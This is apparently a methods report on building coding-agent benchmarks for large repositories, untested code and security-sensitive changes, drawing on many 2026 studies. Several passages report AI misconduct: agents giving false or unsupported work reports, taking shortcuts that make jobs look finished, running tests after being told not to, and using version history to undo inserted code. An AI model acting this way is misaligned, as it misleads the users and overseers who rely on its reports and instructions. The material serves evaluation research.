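As a repository grows, searches tend to return more files. A search for "surcharge" might return six in a small project and 400 at Halden. A change also tends to require edits in more places. *Why coding agents fail in large codebases*, published by Sourcegraph, which sells code search, describes a change to a finance library in which an agent edited two of the seven affected files correctly and never found the other five. Builds and tests tend to take longer, and there are usually more local conventions, such as a rule that every price must go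 through the same rounding function.

A line count measures only how much code an agent has to search, and it measures that poorly. For example, a million lines of generated tables may never turn up in a search, and a small project can be confusing if it has fifty functions called `calculate`.

A repository's size is a poor guide to how many files a fix will touch. According to *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026), fixes in Rust-SWE-bench touch an average of 9.8 files, in projects that average 128,000 lines. Fixes in SWE-bench Verified touch an average of 1.25 files, although SWE-bench projects have over three times as many lines on average.

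How long tests take to run depends on what they do. The tasks in *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) average about 2,249 tests each. Run one after another, that many tests would take under four minutes if each took a tenth of a second, but over three hours if each needed five seconds to start a database.

A project's conventions probably depend more on its history than on its length, and hidden tests often miss them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a way to grade them by checking each patch against a list of requirements written by the project's maintainers, as well as running hidden tests.

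### A collapse at 50,000 lines, but not at 1.9 million

Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how much codebase size matters. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) had four agents translate 21 complete programs into another programming language. The hidden tests ran each program from the command line or through its web interface, so the same tests could grade the original and the translation. On average, the translations passed 91.3% of the tests for programs under 10,000 lines, 66.9% for those between 10,000 and 50,000, and 15.3% for those above 50,000.

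*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien et al., 2026) gave agents a project and the identifier of a known vulnerability in one of the outside libraries it used. The agents had to decide whether the vulnerability affected the project. The paper sorted its 75 cases by project size and scored them in overlapping groups of 25, ranging from about 44,000 lines to 1.9 million. In the group with the largest projects, GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 84.5%.

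F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's "affected" answers that are right, and recall is the share of affected projects that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark has 22 affected cases. If an agent calls 20 cases affected and is right about 16 of them, its precision is 16 / 20 = 80%, its recall is 16 / 22 = 73%, and its F1 is 76%. An agent that always answered "not affected" would be right in 71% of cases, but its F1 would be 0 because it would find none of the affected ones.

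The two results are compatible because repository size affects the two tasks differently. An agent translating a program has to reproduce all of it, so a program ten times as long is roughly ten times the work. To judge a vulnerability, an agent has to find the few places where the project uses the faulty library code and follow the path from there. That path may be no longer in a project of two million lines than in one of 50,000. The median VEX-Bench project has 273,000 lines, more than the largest program in RepoMod-Bench, yet 98.2% of runs finished within the ten-minute limit.

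The failures in RepoMod-Bench also suggest that the agents had trouble with the amount of work. The agents had four hours for each program but stopped after an average of 16 to 39 minutes, depending on the agent. Codex wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines. Other failures had little to do with size. In one translation, a mistake in counting lines caused 96% of the tests to fail, and another program required a complete engine for symbolic algebra. Above 50,000 lines, a program's length was a poor predictor of the agents' scores, which averaged about 10% on a task manager with 55,000 lines and 21% on a PDF tool with 160,000. The low scores may show that agents struggle to keep track of a program's structure across thousands of files, as Li, Ahmed and colleagues conclude, but stopping early would produce similar scores.

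The VEX-Bench result is less precise than it looks. A group of 25 would have about seven affected cases if the proportion matched the full benchmark. An agent that found six of them and raised one false alarm would have an F1 of 86%, and missing one more would lower it to 77%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.2% on the smallest projects to 71.0% on the largest, but its score on the full benchmark had a standard deviation of 11.9 points between runs. The larger projects also tend to be in Java, so the comparison mixes size with language.

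A third study, *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026), measured the relevant code directly. It hid the expected value in a test and asked agents to work it out by reading the repository. The repositories ranged from 1,200 to 775,000 lines. Accuracy fell sharply once the functions that affected the answer totalled more than about 600 lines. It correlated even more strongly with the number of separate inputs the agent had to combine. These relationships were weak (the strongest correlation was −0.234), so most of the variation had other causes. But they give Halden a reason to record how much code a task depends on, as well as the size of the repository.

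### Changing the size and nothing else

Some benchmarks make it impossible to separate size from difficulty. Salesforce's *LoCoBench-Agent* defines difficulty by the amount of code, so its "easy" tasks are also the smallest. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a better design, which keeps the agent and the task the same while changing the codebase. It compares clean and messy versions of the same code, but the method would work just as well for size.

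Halden could take a real change, such as a new fuel surcharge, and give it to the agent in three versions of the repository. The largest is the full repository of five million lines. The smallest keeps only the pricing service, its tests, and everything the service needs to build and run, which might come to 20,000 lines. The middle version restores some unrelated components to reach 500,000 lines. All three versions use the same request, reference patch and hidden tests, and the smallest is the matched control.

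Deleting code can accidentally change the task. If a function is called from 40 places in the full repository but only three in the small one, changing its arguments is a much bigger job in the full version. Halden should leave such changes out of the size test and use them to test reach. It should also keep at least one example of any pattern it expects the agent to copy, or the small version could be the harder one. Building the same service and running the same tests in each version keeps the waiting time similar.

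Here is how 20 such changes might turn out, with one run of each change in each version:

| | 20,000 lines | 500,000 lines | 5 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes passed | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Runs that opened every file in the reference patch | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Median files opened | 9 | 14 | 31 |
| Median tokens | 0.9 million | 1.4 million | 3.1 million |
| Median minutes | 7 | 10 | 24 |

The gap between the smallest and largest versions is 80 − 60 = 20 points. If every successful run opened all the files in the reference patch, then the agent passed 12 of the 13 changes for which it found the right files in the full repository, and 16 of 19 in the smallest version. That would suggest that most of its failures in the full repository come from not finding the code, and that a better search tool might help more than a better model. But the 13 changes may be the easier ones, so Halden should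 check the agent's results on the same 13 in the smallest version. Larger versions also take more tokens and time, even on changes that the agent passes in every version.

While *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) was being built, agents often scored zero because they got lost in a large codebase and edited the wrong files. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), which tested agents on a large system for running software across many machines, found another problem. Some fixes made sense locally but were wrong for the system as a whole.

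Halden can test the other three factors separately. For build time, it can add a ten-minute wait to the build command without changing the code. For reach, it can compare tasks that change two files with tasks that change twelve in the same repository, although these are different tasks and experienced developers need to check them. For conventions, it can run the same task with and without a written guide to the local rules.

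### Keeping the extra code plausible

Halden made its small versions by deleting code, so they contain only real code. Evaluators who start with a small public project have to add code instead, and the obvious ways of doing so have problems. Copying the project many times fills the search results with more near-duplicates than most real repositories would contain. Adding unrelated public projects increases the line count but may not make the search harder. For example, a video game added to a shipping repository is unlikely to contain the word "surcharge", and the agent can ignore its whole directory.

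Code from related projects works better for enlarging a repository. For a shipping program, evaluators might add invoicing, customs and warehouse programs that are connected to the same build and use some of the same words. Before running an agent, they can search each version for the main terms in the request. If "surcharge" returns six files in the small version and seven in the large one, the added code has barely changed the search.

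Evaluators can also show a developer 20 files, half of them added, and ask which ones don't belong. If the developer gets nearly all of them right, an agent may spot the added files too. An agent may also use the version history to undo the commit that added the code, as one did in the experiments by Mahmud and colleagues. Evaluators can prevent this by putting the whole repository into a single first commit, and doing the same for the small control keeps the two comparable.

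### Meta's Harvest benchmark

Meta keeps much of its code in a monorepo, a single repository shared by many projects. In April 2026, Jha and colleagues described using their REAP system to build a benchmark, Harvest, from developers' requests to an AI coding assistant there. Harvest is useful to Halden mainly because it solves the problem that nobody can simply go back to last year's version of a repository like this.

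Meta's version history still contains the old code, but the services around it have changed. Code search indexes only recent versions. Compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some build systems rely on indexes that last only days or weeks. Company policy may also forbid running outdated code near live services.

Meta started with the current repository and reversed only the change it wanted to test. Suppose a developer added a currency field to an invoice in March. An agent tested in June would get June's code without that field, along with the developer's original request. If later changes to the same lines make a clean reversal impossible, Meta has to drop the task. More old changes become impossible to reverse cleanly over time, so Meta has to keep replacing tasks. Halden could try reversing its 400 changes to see how many still reverse cleanly.

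Each task came from a conversation in which the developer made a single request, and from a change that the developer later merged. The researchers removed requests that named the finished change, because an agent could have looked it up in Meta's internal tools. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove requests that tests couldn't grade, such as requests to explain code.

Running every test in the monorepo for every task would have taken too much compute. An existing service at Meta suggested tests that a change was likely to affect, and the researchers kept those whose most recent run on the current code had passed. A language-model agent then read each test and dropped any with no real connection to the change. The agent agreed with the researchers' final judgement on 43 of 50 sampled pairs of changes and tests.

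The researchers ran the remaining tests three times on the code without the change. The first runs often failed because Meta's build system hadn't finished setting up, so they treated the first two as warm-ups and kept a test only if it failed the third time. They also discarded failures with signs of a known infrastructure problem. Halden could require all three runs to fail, since a true fail-to-pass test can't pass without the change. A test that fails at random 10% of the time has a 10% chance of meeting Meta's third-run rule, but only a 0.1% chance of failing three times in a row.

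Jha and colleagues initially ran all the candidate tests once before checking their relevance. Some tests failed only because of infrastructure problems and later passed even when an agent had changed nothing, which inflated the scores. When they checked relevance first, few enough tests remained to run several times, and they ended up with 132 tasks instead of 108.

Five models attempted each of the 132 tasks three times, and their average solve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about one point of it, too close to rank the three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind.

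These rates don't show how much the monorepo's size hurts performance. Harvest has no matched controls, and its most common language is Hack, which Meta developed and few other companies use. The median task changes only 39 lines in two files, so most tasks change only a small part of the monorepo.

There is better evidence that good tools help. An agent with about three times as many tools, including ones for navigating code, consistently solved more tasks than a basic agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, file searches made up 31.4% of the basic agent's tool calls and 13.4% of the better-equipped agent's. Files describing Meta's conventions and build system raised the basic agent's solve rate by 6.4 points but didn't help the better-equipped agent. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that summarises long sessions and keeps notes, which raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's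 score on SWE-bench Pro from 43.6% to 52.7%. That benchmark isn't specifically about very large repositories, though.

Harvest probably makes agents look better than they would in daily use at Meta. It leaves out requests that never led to a merged change, which may include many that the assistant handled badly. It also leaves out longer conversations, vague requests and changes without suitable tests. It includes 132 changes from an initial pool of tens of thousands. Because the code is private, Meta can't release the tasks, and outsiders can't check the scores. They can still reuse the method, including the instructions that Meta gave its language models.

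### Linux and other repositories of millions of lines

The Linux kernel is even larger than Halden's repository. *Towards Better Linux Kernel Fault Localization* (2026) cites a 2024 report that the kernel had passed 40 million lines of code. Because the kernel is public, it is a better test of how agents handle a large codebase than of how they handle an unfamiliar one.

*KGym* (2024) found that the models of the time were poor at fixing kernel crashes. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), the best agent stopped 74% of crashes but scored only about 20% on a stricter measure of its patches. Halden should therefore be careful with tasks that test only whether an error has gone away. Agents did 25% better on the stricter measure when developers had fixed the bug before the model's training cutoff. They may have remembered some of the fixes, although the newer bugs could also be harder.

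*OSFoundry* (2026) avoids most of that problem by using eleven kernel fixes that developers merged after the release of GPT-5.5, the model under test. But with only eleven tasks, one more success raises the score by nine percentage points. Comparable results are hard to find for web browsers, some of which also have many millions of lines.

Other companies have begun to build tests from their own code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, describes a benchmark built by Databricks, which sells data-processing software. According to *Databricks' Internal Coding Benchmark* (2026), the tasks come from merged pull requests in more than ten languages, and ordinary tests grade the solutions. Unlike Harvest's tasks, these need not have begun as requests to an AI assistant.

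## Building tests for code that has no tests

About 140 of Halden's 400 past changes involved code without tests. Hardly any of these could have qualified for a public benchmark, because SWE-bench includes only fixes that came with changes to the project's tests. *Issue2Test* (2025) reports the same rule for SWT-bench-lite, where an agent must write a test for a reported bug.

This rule favours agents that work by running tests. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents attempting SWE-bench tasks and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. In a well-tested project, an agent that breaks something often finds out from an existing test. In an untested project, it has to write its own tests or work out the consequences by reading the code.

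### What agents lose without tests

There is little direct evidence on this. In a closely related experiment, Lin and colleagues left the tests in place but restricted agents' ability to run code. They gave three agents 200 SWE-bench tasks, told them not to run tests, and left the projects' dependencies uninstalled. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 63% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks and 64% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 64% and 67% when it could run anything. Codex with GPT-5.2 resolved 74% and 73%, compared with 73% and 75%.

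These differences are small, but they come from projects that the models may have memorized. Without running code, both agents edited a correct file more than 95% of the time, and Liang and colleagues found that o3 could often identify the right file without being shown any code. Lin and colleagues argue against memorization because an agent's two patches for a task were rarely identical, and because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out, also did about as well without running code. But a model can memorize where a bug is without reproducing the fix, and SWE-bench Verified was selected from tasks that had been public since 2023. Qwen also resolved only 6 to 14% of tasks with or without running code, which left little room for a difference.

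Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed four models' instructions instead, to either encourage or discourage writing new test files. The number of resolved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the projects' own tests were still in place.

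However, *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports that giving two agents a small set of relevant existing tests raised their resolution rates by 8.0 to 9.4%. All of these experiments used well-tested projects, so Halden will have to run its own experiments.

### Five versions of the same task

| Version | What the agent gets | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests | Every existing test that a correct change would still pass | The control |
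| Relevant tests removed | The same, without the tests that run the affected code | Whether the agent can check its work when other tests show only the project's style |
| All tests removed | No tests, test data or test settings | Whether it can also set up testing from nothing |
| Outdated tests | Full tests, plus some that contradict the request | Whether it follows the request and mentions the conflict |
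| Code that won't run | Full tests to read, but no way to run them | How well it works by reading, and whether it admits that the change is untested |

Halden can sort its existing tests by running them before and after the reference patch. Tests that pass both times go into the full version. Tests that pass before the patch but fail after it are usually outdated, because they require behaviour that the request changes. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a real example of such a test.

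Real outdated tests are also safer than artificial ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the SWE-bench part and found that the alterations had broken the test files in 54 of 348 tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of another. Some of the files no longer compiled. If Halden has to write an outdated test itself, it should check that the test passes on the original code.

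Tests also document code by showing how to call a function and what it should return. An agent that can't run the code can still get this information by reading the tests, but removing the tests takes away both the information and the feedback from running them. Comparing results from the two setups gives some idea of whether the information or the feedback matters more.

For the version that won't run, Halden should remove the compiler or interpreter from the agent's machine, because telling the agent not to run tests isn't enough. Lin and colleagues told Claude Code not to, but it still tried about 0.8 times per task, and about half of those attempts gave it a usable result.

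### Removing the tests

Halden starts with changes that have good tests and copies those tests to a place the agent can't reach. A coverage tool, which records the lines of code that each test runs, then identifies the tests that run the affected functions. Deleting these tests from the codebase produces the version without relevant tests.

Deleting every test takes more care. Fixtures (the sample data and set-up code that tests rely on) may contain the right answers, and settings files can reveal which command runs the tests. Some projects keep tests in source files or documentation examples, and an installed copy of the package may include tests too. The version history also contains the old tests, so Halden should put the code into a single first commit in all five versions.

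Next, Halden builds and runs the program. This may fail if the program imports a helper function from the test folder, in which case the function has to stay. Halden then applies the reference patch, restores the hidden tests and their fixtures, and confirms that they pass in every version that can run. For the version that can't run, it grades patches on a separate machine with the compiler or interpreter installed.

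Even after all this, code whose tests were removed still differs from code that never had any. Developers who write tests tend to split their code into small functions that a test can call. Untested code might calculate a price halfway through a function that also updates a live database, which makes the calculation hard for an agent to check. Removing tests probably understates how hard untested code is for agents. Halden should also include some changes to code that never had tests and ask its developers to write tests for them. For the control, the agent can see some of these new tests while the rest stay hidden.

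### Grading when the request leaves something open

Suppose the request is to reject shipments with no weight, and a hidden test requires the message "Weight missing". If that wording appears only in an existing test, an agent could pass with the full tests and fail without them only because it hadn't seen the wording. Halden should either include the wording in the request in all five versions or stop grading it.

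*ExecCritic* (2026) gives agents a rule for writing tests that also works for hidden tests. A test should require an exact value only if the issue, the documentation or an existing public test specifies it. Otherwise, it should check the weakest property that the issue guarantees and the faulty code violates. Here, the test would check that the program rejects the shipment. *BackendForge* (2026) adds a review step that discards hidden tests whose requirements the visible specification doesn't clearly support.

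Hidden tests are one of several possible oracles:

| Oracle | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behavioural tests | Results that the request states | They miss cases that nobody thought of |
| Comparison with a reference program | Thousands of inputs at little cost | It counts every difference as an error, and repeats the reference program's own bugs |
| Properties that must always hold, such as "a heavier shipment never costs less" | Requests with many acceptable answers | A wrong price can satisfy them |
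| Review by people | Readability and reasonable choices that no test anticipated | It is slow, and reviewers disagree |

When code has no tests, the original program's behavior is a useful reference for everything the request doesn't mention. Halden could price 10,000 old shipments before and after the agent's edit and look at every price that changed. Developers can then review the differences without knowing which agent or version produced them.

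### How well agents write tests

An agent working on untested code needs to write good tests. *SWT-Bench* (2024) measured this skill separately by giving an agent the issue from a SWE-bench task and asking for a fail-to-pass test instead of a fix. It also found that keeping only the patches that made one of the agent's own failing tests pass doubled the share of patches that were correct.

*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 62.4% for OpenHands and 45.5% for AssertFlip on the Verified version of SWT-Bench, both using GPT-5-mini. The best recent figures for stronger models come from *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,963 tasks in eight languages. In results reported in September 2026 on 340 of those tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code succeeded on 65.3% and GPT-6 Astra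 in Codex on 56.5%. Opus succeeded on 82.5% of the Python tasks (33 of 40) and 52.5% of the C++ tasks.

By comparison, Opus resolved 97.0% of tasks in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results of 1 September 2026. The tasks and scaffolds differ, and memorisation may have raised this higher score, but a model that scores well at fixing bugs does not necessarily score well at writing tests.

Many failures came from tests that failed for the wrong reason. Opus wrote at least one test that failed on the original code in 89.1% of tasks, but at least one that also passed after the reference patch in only 79.4%. Excluding tasks where another test still failed after the patch leaves 65.3%. In one task from the web framework Express, an agent wrote a test that reproduced the bug, but the test no longer did so after the agent revised it to satisfy the project's style rules. These tasks come from projects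 with existing tests to imitate, so scores could well be lower in a project without tests.

Halden should record whether the agent wrote any tests, but shouldn't treat this as a measure of quality. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% of the tasks that Chen, Peng and colleagues studied and wrote new test files in 2.4% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 63.4% and wrote new test files in 97.6%. Moran (2026) found in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* that when agents' pull requests included both code and tests, the new tests increased coverage in only 35.9% of Java pull requests and 22.5% of Python ones.

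A stricter check is to put deliberate faults into the correct program and measure the share that the agent's tests catch, called the mutation score. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) found that 82.8% of agents' tests for short scenarios passed on the correct program, but only 45.8% caught all the faults they needed to catch. For long scenarios, the figures were 70.8% and 22.7%.

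### Checking the agent's claim of success

Without tests, developers are more likely to rely on the agent's own account of its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). Such claims can be minor, like a wrong file count, or more serious. In one session from a separate set of disputed reports, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

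A much narrower definition gives a much lower rate. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small projects in which taking a shortcut would make the job look finished. Each of the 14 configurations had 12 runs, and most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut.

Halden should therefore score an agent's claim that it fixed the problem separately from its claim that it tested the fix. The first is true if the patch passes the hidden tests, and the second is true if the log shows a relevant test passing on the final version of the code. An agent can truthfully report that its tests passed even if the patch later fails the hidden tests. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 81 to 100% of the commercial agents' failed patches had passed the agents' own checks.

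The log needs a careful reading. A test command can finish without running any tests, as *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) points out. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. Sometimes the log contains a warning that the agent didn't act on. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed submissions. In at least 43, the agent's own output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed it failing.

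A language model can check the reports first. Yang and colleagues' detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. People would still need to check the flags and a sample of the reports with no flags.

### One request in all five versions

Halden charges €40 a day to store a container and €5 a day to insure it:

```
def days_on_site(arrived, collected):
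    return (collected - arrived).days + 1

def storage_fee(arrived, collected):
    return 40 * days_on_site(arrived, collected)

def insurance_fee(arrived, collected):
    return 5 * days_on_site(arrived, collected)
```

The request is "Stop charging storage for the day a container arrives." A container that stays from 3 to 6 March is on site for four days, so its storage fee should fall from €160 to €120 and its insurance should stay at €20. The correct patch subtracts a day inside `storage_fee`. An easy mistake is to delete `+ 1` from `days_on_site`, which also cuts insurance to €15.

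An existing test requires €20 for insurance and belongs in the full version. Another requires €160 for storage, so it is outdated. The hidden tests check for €120 for storage, €20 for insurance, and free storage when a customer collects the container on the day it arrives. They don't check what happens if the collection date is before the arrival date, because the request doesn't cover that case.

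To grade the agent's own tests, Halden puts three faults into the correct program, one at a time. They charge for the arrival day again, charge a minimum of one day, and take a day off the insurance. One set of runs might look like this:

| Version | Agent's patch | Hidden tests | Seeded faults its own tests catch | Final message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests | Deletes `+ 1`, sees the insurance test fail, then changes `storage_fee` | Pass | 1 of 3 | "Fixed, and all tests pass" (true) |
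| Relevant tests removed | Deletes `+ 1` | Fail | 1 of 3 | "Fixed, with no effect on other charges" (false) |
| All tests removed | Deletes `+ 1` | Fail | No tests written | "Fixed and tested" (false) |
| Outdated tests | Changes `storage_fee` and updates the €160 test | Pass | 1 of 3 | "Fixed. One old test contradicted the request, so I updated it" (true) |
| Code that won't run | Reads the insurance test and changes `storage_fee` | Pass | 2 of 3 | "Changed, but I couldn't run it" (true) |

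With the relevant tests removed, the agent wrote a test for €120. It is a fail-to-pass test, so it would count as a success in Multi-SWT-Bench, but it also passes on the agent's faulty patch because it doesn't check insurance. The mutation score of 1 in 3 better shows how little the test covers.

Four of the five messages claim that the problem is fixed, and two of those claims are false, so the false-claim rate is 50%. Dividing by all five runs would give 40% and would make an agent look more reliable simply because it made fewer claims. Halden would need to repeat this on all 20 of its changes, 100 runs in total, before drawing any conclusions about the agent.

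## Building tests for security-sensitive code

About 28 of Halden's 400 past changes were security-sensitive. Suppose an agent adds a web page that shows a customer's saved quote. The page reads the quote's number from the web address, looks up the quote and displays the price. The functional tests open the page as the customer who owns the quote, find the right price and pass. But if the page doesn't check that the customer owns the quote, any customer can change the number in the address and read a competitor's prices.

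Functional tests imitate people using a program as intended, so they miss security flaws that such use doesn't reveal, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) describes how Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports data files, writing 207 lines of Java and 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read the files with a library's default settings, which allowed an uploaded file to specify what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe mode and passed all the tests.

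### Scoring function and security together

Each task therefore needs a functional result and a security result. Suppose Halden's agent attempts 20 security-sensitive tasks:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | 5 | 9 |
| **Doesn't work** | 4 | 2 |

The functional rate is 14 / 20 = 70%. The joint rate, the share of all tasks for which the patch works and is safe, is 5 / 20 = 25%. The unsafe share, the share of working patches that are unsafe, is 9 / 14 = 64%. Halden can use the joint rate to see how often the agent does the whole job, and the unsafe share to judge the risk of merging whatever passes the functional tests. The share of patches that are safe, whether or not they work (9 of 20), is not a useful score because an agent could reach 100% by doing nothing.

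The unsafe share can mislead when two agents solve different tasks. An agent that solves only the six easiest of 20 tasks, three of them safely, has an unsafe share of 50% but a joint rate of only 15%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) addresses this by comparing models only on tasks that all of them solved. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 feature requests for Python projects. On the shared tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were safe, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. But Gemini solved at most 37 tasks in any scaffold, so a few different results could reverse the order.

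### Sensitive code can be familiar

A security task is out-of-distribution only if something in it is new to the model, such as a rule specific to the project, the framework or the language. In one SusVibes task, an agent has to write the Django function that checks a password. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable password. One agent's version returned immediately in some cases, and an outsider could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist. The mistake is subtle, but Django is familiar to models, so novelty is an unlikely cause.

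The best evidence on project rules comes from *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CASE-Bench, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities. Of its 145 tasks, 41 need only a general precaution to make the code safe, 67 need a function from the project, and 37 depend on a rule that exists only in that project. Six models filled in a missing piece of code, with or without seeing the relevant safeguards and the path that untrusted data takes to reach them. Seeing this material raised the joint rate by 3.8 points on tasks that need only a general precaution and by 17.0 points on tasks that depend on a project rule.

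One of the 37 tasks comes from OpenEMR, a medical records program in which any logged-in user could once amend a patient's record. The right permission appeared only in the code for a different page, and neighbouring pages had no check. In 18 attempts, the models wrote no safe and working version when given only the file to complete, but wrote 12 when given the relevant code. With general security advice, they wrote only one, because they either checked that the user had logged in, which wasn't enough, or required administrator rights, which blocked the clinicians.

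Agents can search for such rules, but they rarely do. In CASE-Bench, they came across the relevant safeguard in 27 to 36% of runs, and only 9% of their searches named a security concept. They may also find flawed code before they find the safeguard. On 74 tasks where the project contained similar code with the same flaw, showing the models one such example raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even when the models were also shown the safeguard. Halden should therefore leave its old unprotected pages in the repository during a test.

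*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025) has a design that Halden could copy for testing models on rare frameworks. Models write 28 small web services, such as a forum and a calculator, in each of 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The tests contact the finished service over the web, so the same tests work for every framework, and each service in a common framework can serve as the matched control for the same service in a rare one. OpenAI's o1 wrote fewer working programs in rarer frameworks such as Actix (for Rust) and Lumen (for PHP), and a larger share of the working ones were exploitable. However, Lumen also requires code in several files, which makes it harder regardless of its rarity. o1 also wrote each service only once per framework, so the exploitable share for each framework is based on at most 28 programs.

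Differences between languages are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues report joint rates of 30.0% in C and 10.4% in PHP, but both languages are common, and the C tasks mostly involve memory errors, which agents avoid more often than other flaws. To test an unfamiliar language, Halden should compare it with a familiar one on the same weakness. For example, a Tarn rule might look up a price using text that a customer typed, with the same lookup in Python as the control. In both languages, the database must not treat this text as a command, but the agent has to find out how to ensure that in Tarn.

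### From a past fix to a task

Zhao, Wang and colleagues began with over 20,000 past security fixes and kept Python fixes that also changed the project's tests. For each, they went back to the version just before the fix and removed the whole affected feature. A language model then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning the security risk.

Halden can do this with its quote page. It finds the change in which a developer added the missing permission check, goes back to the version before that change, and removes the whole function that displays a quote. If it removed only the lines around the missing check, the gap would show the agent where to look. Halden then asks the agent for a page that shows a saved quote's route, price and expiry date.

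The functional tests open the page as the customer who owns the quote, and as a manager at that customer's parent company, who is also allowed to see it. The security test first confirms that the page works for the owner. It then logs in as an unrelated customer and checks that no price comes back, whatever the error message. Before running any agent, Halden tries both sets of tests on six versions of the page:

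| Version of the page | Functional tests | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Fail | Fail |
| Old page without the check | Pass | Fail |
| Old page with the fix pasted in as a comment | Pass | Fail |
| The developer's fix | Pass | Pass |
| Another safe page, by someone who hasn't seen the fix | Pass | Pass |
| A page that refuses everyone | Fail | Fail |

Wu and colleagues found that many security tests in an existing collection searched the code for particular words, so an agent could pass some of them by putting those words in a comment. They replaced these with tests that attack the running program. A test suite should also fail a program that refuses everyone. Yu and colleagues had to strengthen the functional tests of six tasks because such a program could pass them.

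Halden should also check that the agent could have known the rule. In eight CASE-Bench tasks, neither the request nor the relevant code revealed the security requirement. If only the developers know the rule about parent companies, an agent that breaks it hasn't overlooked anything.

The version of the code just before a vulnerability was fixed can be years newer than the change that introduced it. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025; formerly *SecureAgentBench*) goes back to that earlier change, so the agent starts from the same code as the original developer, with a similar request. This is more realistic but leaves few usable vulnerabilities. Of 4,993 candidates, 254 had an origin that could be confirmed, and 105 became tasks, all involving memory errors in C or C++. The benchmark is meant to compare agents fairly with people, but every task is one that a person got wrong,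 so the human score is zero by design and an agent can only equal or beat it.

The amount of code removed can also affect the result. Wu and colleagues made three tasks from each of 150 vulnerabilities, asking the agent to write a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Larger tasks lowered the functional rate but not the joint rate, perhaps because an agent filling a small gap tends to follow the unsafe design around it. Halden should remove about the same amount of code from each novel task and its control.

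### Asking for a repair instead

Halden could also leave the old page in place and write, "Customers can see each other's quotes. Please fix this." Such a request names the danger, so it tests whether the agent can use Halden's permission system. The feature request also tests whether the agent realises that it needs to. (VEX-Bench tests yet another skill, judging whether a known flaw in a library affects a project.)

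If an agent passed 16 of 20 repairs but produced safe and working code for only 5 of the 20 matching features, the most likely explanation would be that it can write the security check but doesn't recognize when it's needed. Some of the difference would also come from the amount of work, because the average SusVibes feature takes 175 lines, while the security fix takes about 30.

### Deciding whether a patch is safe

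Static analysis tools search code for dangerous patterns without running it. Yu and colleagues compared the results of two such tools, CodeQL and Joern, with those of tests that attacked the running programs. The attacks succeeded against 21,945 of 28,984 working programs. The tools missed 8,778 (40%) of those vulnerable programs. They also flagged 1,901 (27%) of the 7,039 programs that withstood the attacks, though some of those may have had flaws that the attacks didn't reach.

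The attacks had succeeded against 87% of the programs that the tools flagged, but about three-quarters of all the programs were exploitable. If only 100 programs in 1,000 were exploitable, tools with the same error rates would flag 60 of those 100 and 243 of the other 900, so 60 / 303, or 20%, of the alarms would be correct. The tools also have to support the language and framework, so Halden would have to write its own rules for Tarn.

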